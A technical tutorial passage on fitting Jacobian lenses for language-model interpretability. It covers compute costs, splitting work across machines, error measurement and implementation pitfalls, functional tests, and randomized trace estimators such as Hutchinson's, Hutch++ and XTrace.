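*Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* covers layers 9, 18 and 21 to 27 of a 36-layer model, with layer 35 as the target. Including layers 19 and 20 would have required no extra backward computation, but including layer 0 would have made every pass about a third longer.

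Stopping the backward pass a third of the way up the network would leave out the noisy early layers and save about a third of the arithmetic. On gpt2-medium, those layers needed more prompts to reach a given accuracy, so skipping them can also reduce the number of prompts.

### Splitting the work between machines

Prompts don't depend on one another, so several machines can each fit a lens on their own share, or shard, of the corpus. If one shard has $n_0$ prompts and average $J_0$, and the other has $n_1$ prompts and average $J_1$, the average over all the prompts is

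$$J = \frac{n_0J_0 + n_1J_1}{n_0 + n_1}.$$

The weights matter when the shards differ in size. If one shard has three prompts that average 2 and another has a single prompt that gives 6, the overall average is 3, while the plain average of the two shard results is 4. The shards must also be disjoint, or some prompts count twice. For the Qwen3-8B lens, four machines each took 250 prompts, starting at different points in the same corpus.

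The machines exchange no data until the end, so ten of them finish in about a tenth of the time, using the same total GPU-hours. A shard can be as small as one prompt, in which case a crash loses only the prompt in progress. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* contains lenses for a model of about 280 billion parameters, each merged from separate results for 25 prompts.

One can also divide the output coordinates between machines, as in *jspace lenses*, a set of lenses for five open models. Each machine computes some of the Jacobian's rows on every prompt, and the rows are then stacked. Repeating the forward pass on every machine adds little computation, but there is no usable lens until every machine finishes. Splitting the prompts between machines instead gives each one a complete but noisier lens, and comparing these lenses provides a check on the noise.

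Results from separate shards can be merged because the lens is a mean. Gurnee and colleagues also tried taking the median of each entry over prompts, which would reduce the influence of extreme ones. Medians of separate shards don't combine into the overall median, so an exact median requires keeping every prompt's matrices. For Inkling's 65 source layers, these matrices take 9.8 gigabytes per prompt in 32-bit precision, or 2.5 terabytes for 250 prompts. A mean needs only a running total of 9.8 gigabytes. The mean also performed slightly better at surfacing intermediate concepts in Sonnet 4.5 when the target was the next-to-last layer, so there is little reason to use the median.

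### The largest public fits

The most thorough public fit on a very large model is *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*. It used two machines with eight H200 GPUs each, and each machine processed 125 prompts in 18.6 hours. Each prompt took about 526 seconds for 96 batched backward passes. The fit used just under 300 GPU-hours in total, or about $1,200 at an assumed rental price of $4 per GPU-hour. The default 1,000 prompts would take about 1,200 GPU-hours.

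Judging by the formula, this fit was far from efficient. At 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations in 526 seconds, each of the eight GPUs averaged about 15 trillion operations per second, or 1.5% of an H200's rated peak for 16-bit arithmetic. The model's weights were stored in a 4-bit format and had to be expanded during the computation, and mixtures of experts are hard to run efficiently on short texts. Either could explain part of the gap. A more optimized implementation might run several times faster without any approximation.

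Fireworks AI's *J Lens Kimi K3 Qwen* describes a later lens fit for a larger model, Kimi K3, which has a hidden size of 7,168. According to SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the model has 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active per token. Fireworks AI used only 14 short passages and a sample of the layers. Each passage took about 5.25 hours on eight B300 GPUs, for a total of about 592 GPU-hours.

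Kimi K3 thus needed 36 times as many GPU-hours per passage as Inkling, on newer hardware. Its size doesn't explain the difference, because the one passage that Fireworks AI shows in detail has only 39 tokens, and the formula gives slightly less arithmetic for it than for a 128-token prompt on Inkling. The Kimi fit took 2.6 seconds per row and the Inkling fit 0.09 seconds, as one would expect if the Kimi fit processed rows singly or in small batches. The short passages also wasted computation, because the fit excluded the first 16 positions and the last one. This left 22 of 39 positions, whereas the same rule would leave 111 of 128.

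The table puts these fits beside gpt2-medium and a small model on a laptop.

| Model | Active parameters | Hidden size | Prompts | Hardware | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-medium | 0.36 billion | 1,024 | 100 | one L4 | 22 to 24 seconds |
| deepseek-coder-1.3b | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 40 | Apple M4 laptop | 9 minutes |
| Inkling | 41 billion | 6,144 | 250 | eight H200s | 8.8 minutes |
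| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 7,168 | 14 | eight B300s | 5.25 hours |

Any laboratory that can train or serve a model of this size can therefore already afford to compute one exact lens. Others can then use that lens for free. The *jacobian lens* collection, for example, has ready-made lenses for open models that load with Anthropic's library.

### When one lens is not enough

Fitting even a small model on a laptop can take many hours. The laptop fit in the table comes from *jspace-lenses*, a separate project from the similarly named collection above, and ran overnight. At the same pace, 1,000 prompts would take more than six days. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, describes a 100-prompt fit of a model with 0.8 billion parameters that took about 11 hours on a laptop. The obvious way to save time is to use fewer prompts, and according to the reference documentation, about 100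 are enough for a usable fit.

Studying how a model develops during training multiplies the compute by the number of checkpoints. A hundred checkpoints of a model like Inkling would take about 30,000 GPU-hours at 250 prompts each. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the J-lens and proposes reading an activation by passing it through the model's own remaining layers with a simplified form of attention. Even with only 100 prompts, fitting the J-lens took 18 times as long as this method on SmolLM3-3B and 44 times as long on OLMo3-7B.

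Comparing versions of the lens takes a lot of computation for the same reason. The R-lens, for example, treats some factors as constants in the backward pass, so it can't reuse the rows computed for an ordinary J-lens. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides both lenses for eight models, which took 16 fits of only 25 prompts each.

Making separate lenses for different kinds of context can take much less computation than running separate fits, if each kind is a group of source positions, like the clusters of activations in the J++ lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey. Step 3 of the algorithm yields a vector for every source position before step 4 averages them, so one can add each vector to its group's total. This takes more memory but no more backward passes. However, each group has fewer positions to average over, so rare groups need a larger corpus.

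Dividing by target position takes much more computation, because step 2 puts a signal at every target at once and the backward pass adds up their effects. In *J-space, open models*, Elie measured how strongly an activation affects the output a given number of tokens later. Separating these distances exactly takes $d$ backward passes for every target position. Elie first used 128-token texts, then repeated the measurement on two models with 4,096-token texts, using only 160 target positions per text. This cut the number of passes by a factor of 26, and the recombined results still correlated at 0.996 and 0.987 with the standard fits. In the longer texts, the effect in the middle layers faded faster than the short ones had suggested. An AI agent designed some of these experiments and ran them almost autonomously, so they deserve an independent check.

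Computing a separate Jacobian for every prompt is the most demanding case. It can be worth doing because the direction that raises a given token's score varies with context. Gu and colleagues measured this variation and proved a limit on how well any single direction can match the context-specific ones. Halfway through the network, the average cosine similarity can't exceed 0.30 on SmolLM3-3B or 0.35 on OLMo3-7B. The J-lens averages this variation away on purpose, so the limit matters mainly for explaining what happened on a particular prompt. On Inkling, the full matrices for one prompt take about 1.2 GPU-hours and, unlike the averaged lens, must be recomputed for every new prompt.

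## How the error of an estimated Jacobian is measured

An estimate of the averaged Jacobian is subject to sampling error, estimator error and the linearity gap, and only estimator error comes from using a method that takes less compute. Suppose a network with a single coordinate has a derivative of 1 on half of all prompts and 5 on the other half, so the true average is 3. If a sample of four prompts contains three with a derivative of 5, its exact average is 4. The difference of 1 is sampling error, which comes from using a limited corpus. If a method that takes less compute returns 4.2 on the same four prompts, the extra 0.2 is estimator error. Even the true average is off by 2 on every prompt, because each prompt's derivative is either 1 or 5. This error is the linearity gap, the distance between the network and any single linear map.

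Exact fits also have sampling error and a linearity gap, so a fair test of an approximate method measures only the estimator error it adds. One can measure this by comparing its results with an exact fit on the same prompts. If an exact fit would take too long, one can rerun the approximate method on the same prompts with new random numbers, but this reveals only the random part of the error and misses, for example, weak directions that the method drops every time.

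When sampling error and estimator error are independent, their squares add. If they are 10% and 5%, the total is √(0.10² + 0.05²), or 11.2%. Reducing the estimator error to 1% would lower the total only to 10.05%, so making the estimator error much smaller than the sampling error from the corpus has little benefit.

### Comparing two halves of a corpus

Nobody knows the true averaged Jacobian of a large model, but one can measure sampling error without it. The method is to split the prompts into two disjoint halves and fit a matrix to each:

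$$A = J + E_A, \qquad B = J + E_B.$$

Here $J$ is the true average, and the two errors are independent. Let $e$ be the size of each error relative to $J$, in the Frobenius norm. The cosine similarity of two matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their Frobenius norms. Because the errors are unrelated, their products with each other and with $J$ nearly cancel over millions of entries. The numerator is therefore about $\|J\|_F^2$, while each squared norm is about $(1+e^2)\|J\|_F^2$. This gives

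$$\cos(A, B) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^2}, \qquad e \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{\cos(A,B)} - 1}.$$

An error of 10% gives a cosine of 0.99, an error of 50% gives 0.8, and an error as large as the matrix gives 0.5. A fairly high cosine can therefore correspond to a substantial error. If each half also uses a randomized estimator with its own random numbers, $e$ includes the random part of the estimator error.

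Merging the halves reduces the error to $e/\sqrt{2}$, and the difference $A - B$ has relative size $\sqrt{2}\,e$. Half of that difference therefore estimates the error of the merged lens.

The two samples need to be disjoint, because overlap makes the error look smaller than it is. For small errors, two disjoint halves give a cosine of about $1 - e^2$, but comparing one half with the full fit that contains it gives about $1 - e^2/4$, which understates the squared error by a factor of four.

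### Subtracting the identity

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a small change to the stream carries through unchanged, along with any effect it has on the layers' outputs. The Jacobian is therefore the identity matrix plus a matrix $R$ that represents this effect. Any two models with the same hidden size share the identity part, even if they have nothing else in common. In *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, the Jacobians of a randomly initialized model and the fully trained model had a cosine similarity of 0.509. After subtracting the identity from both, it was 0.008, as expected for an untrained model.

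The formula for two halves explains the first figure, with the identity as the common signal and the two unrelated $R$ matrices as the errors. If the two $R$ matrices are equally large, a cosine of 0.509 means that each is about as large as the identity. If instead the random model's layers do almost nothing, the trained model's $R$ must be about 1.7 times as large as the identity.

The same release gives a noise floor, the disagreement to expect from sampling alone. Two fits of one checkpoint on disjoint sets of 25 prompts had a cosine of 0.9870, which implies an error of 11.5% in each. The release doesn't specify whether this cosine refers to the raw matrix or only to the learned part, which is the matrix minus the identity. If it refers to the raw matrix, the error in the learned part is roughly 13% to 16% instead of 11.5%.

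Interpreting small changes requires a noise floor. The estimated Jacobians of two Olmo checkpoints 1,814 steps apart, late in training, had a cosine of 0.9735. If their errors are independent, the observed cosine is the true cosine times the noise floor. The true cosine would then be about 0.986, and roughly half of the apparent change would be noise. If both Jacobians were fitted on the same prompts, some of the noise would cancel, and the true cosine would be closer to 0.9735.

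### Mistakes that look like noise

Comparing two halves can't reveal an error that affects both in the same way, as a programming mistake usually does. The first four mistakes in this table break the conventions involved in the Olmo release's four wrong attempts.

| Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|
| Using the residual stream that enters a layer, not the one that leaves it | Gives the neighboring layer's Jacobian |
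| Choosing the wrong target layer | Adds or omits the effect of a layer |
| Including the last token position as a source | Adds a term close to the identity, because that position affects only itself |
| Pooling positions from all prompts | Gives longer prompts more weight |
| Averaging over targets separately for each source | Gives later source positions more weight |

The last mistake is easy to make because the lens's definition uses an average over pairs of positions. *REVEAL* (2026) warns that replacing the sum over targets with a uniform mean over pairs generally reweights the source positions. The weights change when one takes a separate mean for each source. In the earlier example with two positions, summing over targets gave 5 for each source, while separate means give 2.5 and 5, which doubles the second source's weight relative to the first's.

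The off-by-one layer matched a published lens at a cosine of 0.96, which the Olmo release describes as close enough to look like noise. But two equally noisy fits with that cosine would each have an error of 20%, well above the 11.5% measured on Olmo 3. The comparison with the published lens used a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, so the noise floor might not transfer exactly. Still, measuring the noise floor first would have given good reason to suspect a mistake. The corrected code matched the published lens at 0.9984 across 12 tokens.

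Several exact checks don't require a published lens. The Jacobian from the target layer to itself must be the identity, and changing a later token must not affect an earlier output. Replacing the fitted matrix with the identity must reproduce the logit lens exactly, provided both use the same final normalization.

### How many prompts are enough

If prompts are independent, sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Given an error of 11.5% at 25 prompts, the expected error is 18% at 10 prompts, 5.7% at 100 and 1.8% at 1,000.

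Measurements on gpt2-medium followed the square-root rule, but the error at layer 4 was about four times the error at layer 20. Matching layer 20's accuracy at layer 4 would therefore take about 16 times as many prompts. Each prompt also takes more than four times as long at layer 4, so reaching the same relative error there takes about 70 times as much computation.

A small corpus seems to be enough for reading concepts from activations. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 10 prompts, the J-lens already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more prompts brought only modest gains. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, reports a replication of the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and also finds that 10 prompts of 128 tokens seem to work well.

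An error of 18% can do so little harm because it is spread over a very large matrix. With a hidden size of 4,096 and a learned part as large as the identity, $J$ has a Frobenius norm of about 90, so the error has a norm of about 16. If the error is spread evenly, it changes the product $u^\top J h$, for unit vectors $u$ and $h$, by about 16/4,096, or 0.004. By comparison, the identity part alone contributes 0.05 to the product when $u$ is a token vector whose cosine with the activation $h$ is only 0.05. This calculation is optimistic, because real errors are less evenly spread and unusual prompts can produce large errors in a few directions.

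There is similar evidence from image models. *JLD* (2026) uses a Jacobian lens on a vision encoder to measure how different two images look. The directions fitted on 10 images had an overlap of 0.877 with those fitted on 100, where 1 means identical subspaces, but the correlations used to evaluate the method changed by less than 0.002. Changing the target from the final output to the next block reduced the overlap much more, to 0.510.

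Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, fitted lenses to models that take both images and text. In one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, the broad pattern across layers stayed the same when they changed the size of the fitting set. This is weaker evidence about individual readouts, because a pattern that summarizes thousands of directions can stay the same despite errors that would change the top few tokens.

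### Testing what the lens can do

The Frobenius norm weights errors in every direction equally, including directions that no one reads. A functional test instead measures whether the lens still works for its intended use. Gurnee and colleagues used three such tests, which can also be used to compare an approximate lens with an exact one.

To test readouts, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate concept, such as the spider in the question about legs. The concept is a single token that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. A lens recovers it at $k$ if the token is among the top $k$ in any layer's readout at one chosen position. The lens's score is the area under the curve of the fraction of concepts recovered against the logarithm of $k$. A lens that always ranked the right concept first would score 1.

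The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step questions and word associations, but large on multilingual prompts, poetry, typos and the order of operations in arithmetic. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets the next token was a period or a line break, and a lens trained to predict the output tends to show that token.

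The second test removes the activation's component along the concept's lens vector and uses KL divergence to measure how much the model's output distribution changes. On two-step questions, removing J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as removing logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. The third test is the concept swap from the two-step experiments. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both had a success rate of 70%. On these two models and Haiku 4.5, J-lens swaps succeeded substantially more often than swaps with the other two lenses.

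A concept counts as recovered if it appears at any layer, so an estimate can score well on concept recovery even if it is inaccurate at some layers. According to the review, intermediate concepts probably remain present in late layers, where the logit lens works well, so the test may hide much of the J-lens's advantage in earlier layers. For the same reason, it could fail to detect an estimator that ruins the early layers. Comparisons of estimators should therefore report scores layer by layer.

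The reviewer also expects errors to matter more for interventions than for readouts, and the geometry supports this. Suppose the error in a J-lens vector is half as long as the true vector and perpendicular to both it and the activation. Projecting out the estimated vector then removes only 80% of the activation's component along the true vector, and changes an unrelated direction by 40% of that component's size. A stronger edit removes more of the component but also increases the unrelated change.

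Rank-based tests can also give good scores to a lens that mostly shows common tokens. On GPT-2 small, keeping only the largest 1% of the fitted matrix's entries produced a lens that beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers in ranking the model's next token, whereas the full matrix had lost at all 11. But across 60 prompts, only nine different tokens came first, and the top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces. This problem was visible in the tokens themselves but not in the average rank. The entries that were kept traced back to two coordinates known for unusually large activations.

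### What no estimator can fix

The linearity gap would remain even with an unlimited corpus and exact derivatives. The noise floor gives a rough idea of its size. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, an error of 11.5% at 25 prompts corresponds to about 57% at one prompt. A typical prompt's Jacobian, even after averaging over token positions, therefore differs from the overall average by more than half the average's norm.

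The earlier two-by-two example showed that averaging changes singular values, and the change can be drastic. Suppose one prompt's Jacobian doubles the first coordinate and erases the second, while another's does the opposite. Each has singular values 2 and 0, but their average is the identity, whose singular values are both 1. Ostrow and colleagues generalize this construction to matrices of any size. Each matrix's singular values fall off exponentially, but their average tends to a flat spectrum. In four open models, they found that the leading singular values and directions of the average differed visibly from those of individual Jacobians. This matters for testing low-rank estimators, because one that captures each prompt's Jacobian well may still miss much of the average.

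A separate limitation is that a Jacobian describes the effects of small changes in every direction, including directions that never occur in practice. Real activations occupy a thin, curved region of the residual stream, called the activation manifold. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) prove that, under mild technical conditions, one can alter a network's behavior off this manifold, and thereby its J-lens, without changing any output on real data. A perfect score on ordinary text is therefore not enough to determine what the J-lens should show.

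Mackey and colleagues tested versions of the lens that keep only the part of the Jacobian that acts along the manifold. These performed much worse than the full lens, partly because the responses canceled in the middle and late layers. The full lens's success therefore depends partly on how the network behaves away from real activations. Regression methods use only real activations, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* describes how non-Gaussian activations make the best linear readout differ from the averaged Jacobian.

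An exact lens can also fail by giving some directions too much weight. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's own next token at every layer tested on GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers on GPT-2 medium. Increasing the corpus for the smaller model from 30 to 150 sequences barely changed the result, so sampling error was probably not the main cause. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did much better.

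The choice of test explains part of this failure. Next-token prediction was the only comparison in which the J-lens also came last on Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues consider that result desirable, because the directions that best predict an output aren't the ones that best reveal how the model reached it. But the GPT-2 lenses also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to dismiss because the tool is meant to capture effects on later text.

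Separate measurements on gpt2-medium suggest a cause. The Jacobian's strongest directions amplified their inputs about ten times as much as the direct path through the residual stream, which favored grammar and punctuation over meaning. Adding a multiple of the identity reduces their relative weight:

$$J_\lambda = J + \lambda I.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary J-lens. As $\lambda$ grows, the identity dominates and the result approaches the logit lens. Increasing $\lambda$ improved agreement with the model's next-token predictions at every layer. At layer 12 the score reached 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens, so a mixture did better than either lens alone.

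These results come from one small model, with some samples of only 32, and larger models may not need the correction. Tuning $\lambda$ for next-token agreement also favors directions that predict the output, and this same tendency makes the tuned lens skip intermediate steps. If a lens is meant to reveal those steps, choosing $\lambda$ by how well the lens recovers known intermediate concepts would be better.

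## Random probes for single numbers: trace, norm and effective rank

Frobenius norms and cosine similarities are single numbers, and a few products are often enough to estimate them without computing the matrix. The basic tool is Hutchinson's estimator, which approximates the trace of a square matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. One multiplies the matrix $A$ by a random vector $z$, called a probe, and takes the dot product of the result with $z$:

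$$z^\top A z = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, z_i z_j.$$

If the coordinates of $z$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then $z_iz_j$ has mean 0 when $i$ and $j$ differ, and $z_i^2$ has mean 1. The off-diagonal entries of $A$ therefore contribute nothing to the mean of $z^\top A z$, which equals the trace of $A$. The same result holds for any random vector $z$ if the mean of $zz^\top$ is the identity matrix. The usual choices are coordinates of plus or minus one with equal probability (sign probes) and standard normal coordinates (Gaussian probes).

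The matrix $J(1,1)$ from the first two-by-two example has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), so its trace is 8. The sign probe (1, 1) gives an estimate of 12 and (1, −1) gives 4. Reversing both signs of a probe doesn't change its estimate. The mean estimate is therefore 8, but each individual estimate is off by 4.

Each probe of a Jacobian takes one JVP or one VJP. As in the full fit, a single backward pass gives the VJP at every earlier layer, and the dot product of $z$ with each VJP estimates the trace of that layer's Jacobian.

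### How noisy a probe is

Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, give the variance of the average of $s$ independent probes. For a symmetric matrix it is

$$\text{sign probes: } \frac{2}{s}\sum_{i \ne j} A_{ij}^2, \qquad \text{Gaussian probes: } \frac{2}{s}\,\|A\|_F^2.$$

The diagonal adds no noise to a sign-probe estimate, because $z_i^2$ is always 1. Jacobians are generally not symmetric, so these formulas must use the symmetric part, $(A + A^\top)/2$, which gives the same value of $z^\top A z$ as $A$ for every $z$. In the example, the symmetric part has 3 and 5 on the diagonal and 2 in both off-diagonal entries. One sign probe then has a variance of 2 × (4 + 4) = 16, which matches the error of 4 above. A Gaussian probe has a variance of 84 and a typical error of 9.2.

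The identity part of a Jacobian between two layers adds exactly the hidden size, $d$, to every sign-probe estimate of the trace, so all the noise comes from the learned part, $R$. If $R$ has the same Frobenius norm as the identity, one sign probe has a typical error of at most $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 1.8% of $d$ when $d$ is 6,144. Dividing the trace by $\sqrt{d}\,\|J\|_F$ gives the Jacobian's cosine similarity to the identity, which measures how closely the later layers resemble a plain copy.

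### The diagonal and the Frobenius norm

To estimate the diagonal itself, one multiplies $Az$ by $z$ entry by entry instead of taking the dot product. For $J(1,1)$, the two sign probes give (3, 9) and (3, 1), which average to the correct diagonal, (3, 5). The total expected squared error across the diagonal is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries divided by $s$.

Estimating the diagonal takes many more probes than estimating the trace. If the norm of each row's off-diagonal entries is about equal to the magnitude of its diagonal entry, one probe estimates each diagonal entry with an error of about 100%, and 100 probes reduce the error to about 10%. The trace estimate is much more accurate because it sums thousands of diagonal estimates, whose errors largely cancel.

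The squared Frobenius norm of $J$ is the trace of $J^\top J$. Substituting that matrix into Hutchinson's estimator gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jz\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\big[z^\top J^\top J z\big] = \text{tr}(J^\top J) = \|J\|_F^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the mean over probes. One JVP per probe is enough, and there is no need to form $J^\top J$. The squared length of a VJP, $\|J^\top z\|^2$, has the same mean. In the example, $Jz$ is (3, 9) for the first sign probe and (3, −1) for the second. Their squared lengths, 90 and 10, average to 50, as they should.

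The square of each entry of $Jz$ estimates the squared length of the corresponding row of $J$. With $s$ Gaussian probes, the relative error is $\sqrt{2/s}$ for every row, however large the other rows are. Multiplying $Jz$ by the unembedding matrix before squaring gives estimates of the squared lengths of the J-lens vectors for the whole vocabulary. With fifty probes, each of these estimates has a relative error of about 20%.

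### Effective rank determines the error

The eigenvalues of $J^\top J$ are the squared singular values of $J$, so the variance of $\|Jz\|^2$ for a Gaussian probe is $2\sum_i \sigma_i^4$. Dividing by the square of the mean gives the relative variance:

$$\frac{2\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big)^2} = \frac{2}{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}.$$

The number $r$ is the effective rank, also known as the participation ratio. It equals 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, and the ordinary rank if all the nonzero singular values are equal. *Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026) uses it to count the independent changes a Jacobian transmits, as part of a theory of conscious experience. Multiplying $J$ by a nonzero constant leaves $r$ unchanged, so the scale factor that differs between implementations of the lens does not affect it.

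With $s$ Gaussian probes, the estimate of the squared norm has a relative error of $\sqrt{2/(rs)}$, where $r$ is the effective rank. When this error is small, the relative error of the norm itself is about half as large. A larger hidden size doesn't increase the error by itself, and it reduces the error if the effective rank grows with it.

| Effective rank | Error of squared norm, one probe | Probes for 5% error |
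|---|---|---|
| 6,144 (flat spectrum at that hidden size) | 1.8% | 1 |
| 480 | 6.5% | 2 |
| 10 | 45% | 80 |
| 1 | 141% | 800 |

If ten directions had a singular value of 10 and all the others had a singular value of 1, the effective rank at a hidden size of 6,144 would be 480. A few strong directions can lower the effective rank a lot, but a dozen or so probes would still be plenty.

The introductory example for Matfree, a JAX library for such calculations, is near the bottom of the table. It estimates the trace of a two-by-two matrix $A^\top A$, and the exact trace is 506. The effective rank of $A$ is almost exactly 1, and a single sign probe gives either 6 or 1,006. After 10,000 probes the estimate is 504, within the typical error of 5 that the variance formula predicts.

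One Gaussian probe estimates the Frobenius norm of any matrix to within a factor of ten with a probability of at least 92%, according to Epperly and colleagues. Two probes raise this to 99% and three to 99.9%. That is accurate enough to find prompts whose Jacobians are orders of magnitude larger than usual, which one might then leave out of a lens. For finer distinctions, the spread among the separate probes' estimates gives an error bar without extra probes.

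### Estimating the effective rank itself

The numerator of $r$ is the square of $\|J\|_F^2$, which the probes already estimate. Following each JVP with a VJP gives $J^\top J z$, and the mean of $\|J^\top J z\|^2$ is the denominator, $\sum_i \sigma_i^4$. In the example, the two sign probes give 4,050 and 50, with a mean of 2,050. The effective rank is therefore 2,500/2,050, or 1.22.

Reverse mode alone is also enough. For two independent probes $u$ and $v$,

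$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[(J^\top u \cdot J^\top v)^2\big] = \sum_i \sigma_i^4.$$

A single pair of Gaussian probes gives a relative error of at least 141%. But $k$ probes form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so 50 VJPs give 1,225 pairs. If many singular values are similar in size, the pairs are nearly independent and the error falls to about 4%.

An estimate of effective rank must leave out the pairs that match a probe with itself. Calculating the effective rank of the sample covariance matrix of the $k$ products includes those pairs, so the result can never exceed $k$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes this calculation as the typical way to compute a participation ratio. Its result is close to $1/(1/r + 1/k)$, where $r$ is the true effective rank. With about 50 probes, a flat spectrum with an effective rank of 6,144 would therefore appear to have one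 of about 50.

### Hutch++: removing the dominant part

When a few directions dominate, one can calculate their contribution exactly and leave only the rest to chance. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, do this by dividing a budget of $m$ products with $A$ into thirds:

1. Multiply $A$ by $m/3$ random vectors. The results point mostly along the dominant directions of $A$, and making them perpendicular and of unit length gives a basis $Q$. Randomized singular value decomposition begins with the same step.
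2. Multiply $A$ by the columns of $Q$ and compute $\text{tr}(Q^\top A Q)$, the exact trace of the part of $A$ within that subspace.
3. Draw $m/3$ new probes, subtract from each its component in the subspace, and apply Hutchinson's estimator to what is left.

The estimate is the sum of the traces from steps 2 and 3. Suppose a symmetric matrix has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and a thousand eigenvalues of 1, so its trace is 2,000. One Gaussian probe has a typical error of about 1,415, or 71% of the trace. If $Q$ contains the dominant direction, step 2 computes that direction's contribution of 1,000 exactly. One Gaussian probe of the remainder then has a typical error of about 45, or 2.2% of the full trace.

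Hutch++ has its strongest guarantee for positive semidefinite matrices, those for which $z^\top A z$ is never negative, which always include $J^\top J$. The eigenvalues of such a matrix can't be negative, so after the $k$ largest are removed, none of the rest can exceed $\text{tr}(A)/k$. This limits the Frobenius norm of the remainder to $\text{tr}(A)/\sqrt{k}$. Averaging $k$ probes divides the error by another $\sqrt{k}$, which leaves an error of order $\text{tr}(A)/k$. Hutch++ therefore needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ products to reach a relative error $\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for plain probing. Meyer and colleagues also proved that, up to a logarithmic factor, no method based on such products can do better in the worst case.

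For an error of $\varepsilon$, Hutch++ needs at most $5/\varepsilon + 7$ products, while plain probing needs up to $2/\varepsilon^2$. At an error of 1%, these bounds are 507 and 20,000 products. With a hidden size of 6,144, plain probing could therefore take more products than computing the trace exactly, which takes 6,144.

Hutch++ has a smaller advantage for the Frobenius norm of a Jacobian. In step 1, each multiplication by $J^\top J$ takes a JVP and a VJP, which raises the total for a 1% error to about 700 products. Plain probing needs $2/(r\varepsilon^2)$ products, which is fewer than 700 if the effective rank $r$ is above about 30. Hutch++ can do much better than its guarantee when the singular values fall quickly, but the effective rank is usually small in that case.

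### XTrace, and when neither method helps

Hutch++ uses some of its random vectors only to find the subspace and others only to probe the remainder. *XTrace* (Epperly, Tropp and Webber, 2023) uses every vector for both. It leaves out one vector at a time, builds $Q$ from the others, and probes the remainder with the one left out. It then averages the resulting estimates, and their spread gives an error bar. Linear algebra recovers all of these estimates from $m$ products in two batches. A variant for positive semidefinite matrices, XNysTrace, needs only one batch. *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) keeps separate vectors for the two tasks but automatically chooses how many to use for each to reach a given accuracy.

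None of this helps much when the spectrum is nearly flat. A small subspace then contains little of the trace, but Hutch++ still uses two thirds of its products to find and measure it. Only a third remain for probing, so its error is about 1.7 times that of plain Gaussian probing. In their survey, Epperly and colleagues compare the methods on a 4,096-row matrix from quantum physics. All the methods did about equally well when its eigenvalues fell slowly, and even plain probing gave three correct digits. When the eigenvalues fell quickly, XNysTrace was the most accurate, followed by XTrace, with Hutch++ well ahead of plain probing.

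The $1/\varepsilon$ guarantee also doesn't cover the trace of the Jacobian itself, because the Jacobian is generally not positive semidefinite. Its positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel, so the trace may be close to zero even if the matrix is large. An error that is small relative to the norm can then be large relative to the trace.

### A test on neural tangent kernels

Hazelden (2025), in *Fast Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment, Norm and Effective Rank via Trace Estimation*, tested these estimators on the Jacobians of small networks with respect to their weights. If $J_\theta$ is such a Jacobian, the neural tangent kernel is the matrix $J_\theta J_\theta^\top$, which describes how a small step of gradient descent changes the network's outputs. It is positive semidefinite, and multiplying it by a vector takes one VJP and one JVP.

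The first network had 15 layers of 64 units and received 50 inputs, which gave a kernel with 3,200 rows. Computing the exact trace took 1.96 seconds. Hutch++ took about 0.06 seconds, 33 times faster, to reach a relative error below one in a million, using about 600 kernel products. About a sixth of those products were used to find the subspace, so around 100 directions must have contained nearly the whole trace.

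The second network was recurrent, and its kernel covered all 48,000 entries of the hidden state across time steps. Computing the exact trace took 26 minutes. At low accuracy, plain probing was fastest, and a variant that used only JVPs came within 1% of the exact trace in less than 0.1 seconds, over 10,000 times faster than the exact computation. Hutch++ was faster for errors below about 0.1%, and took about 10 seconds to reach 0.01%. Forward mode suited this network because it had only 14,592 weights, far fewer than the kernel had rows. In the first network, which had more weights than outputs, a VJP-only variant was fastest at low accuracy.

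For a small image classifier with a kernel of 5,120 rows, Hazelden also used Hutch++ to estimate the norm, the effective rank, and the alignment (the cosine similarity between the kernels before and after training). With sixty samples, each estimate was within 1% of the exact value and took about 1% of the time of an exact calculation. Reducing the error to 0.01% took 7.5% of the exact time for the norm and the alignment, but about 25% for the effective rank. The one-sided formula for effective rank in Hazelden's appendix has a misprint that omits the square on the numerator.

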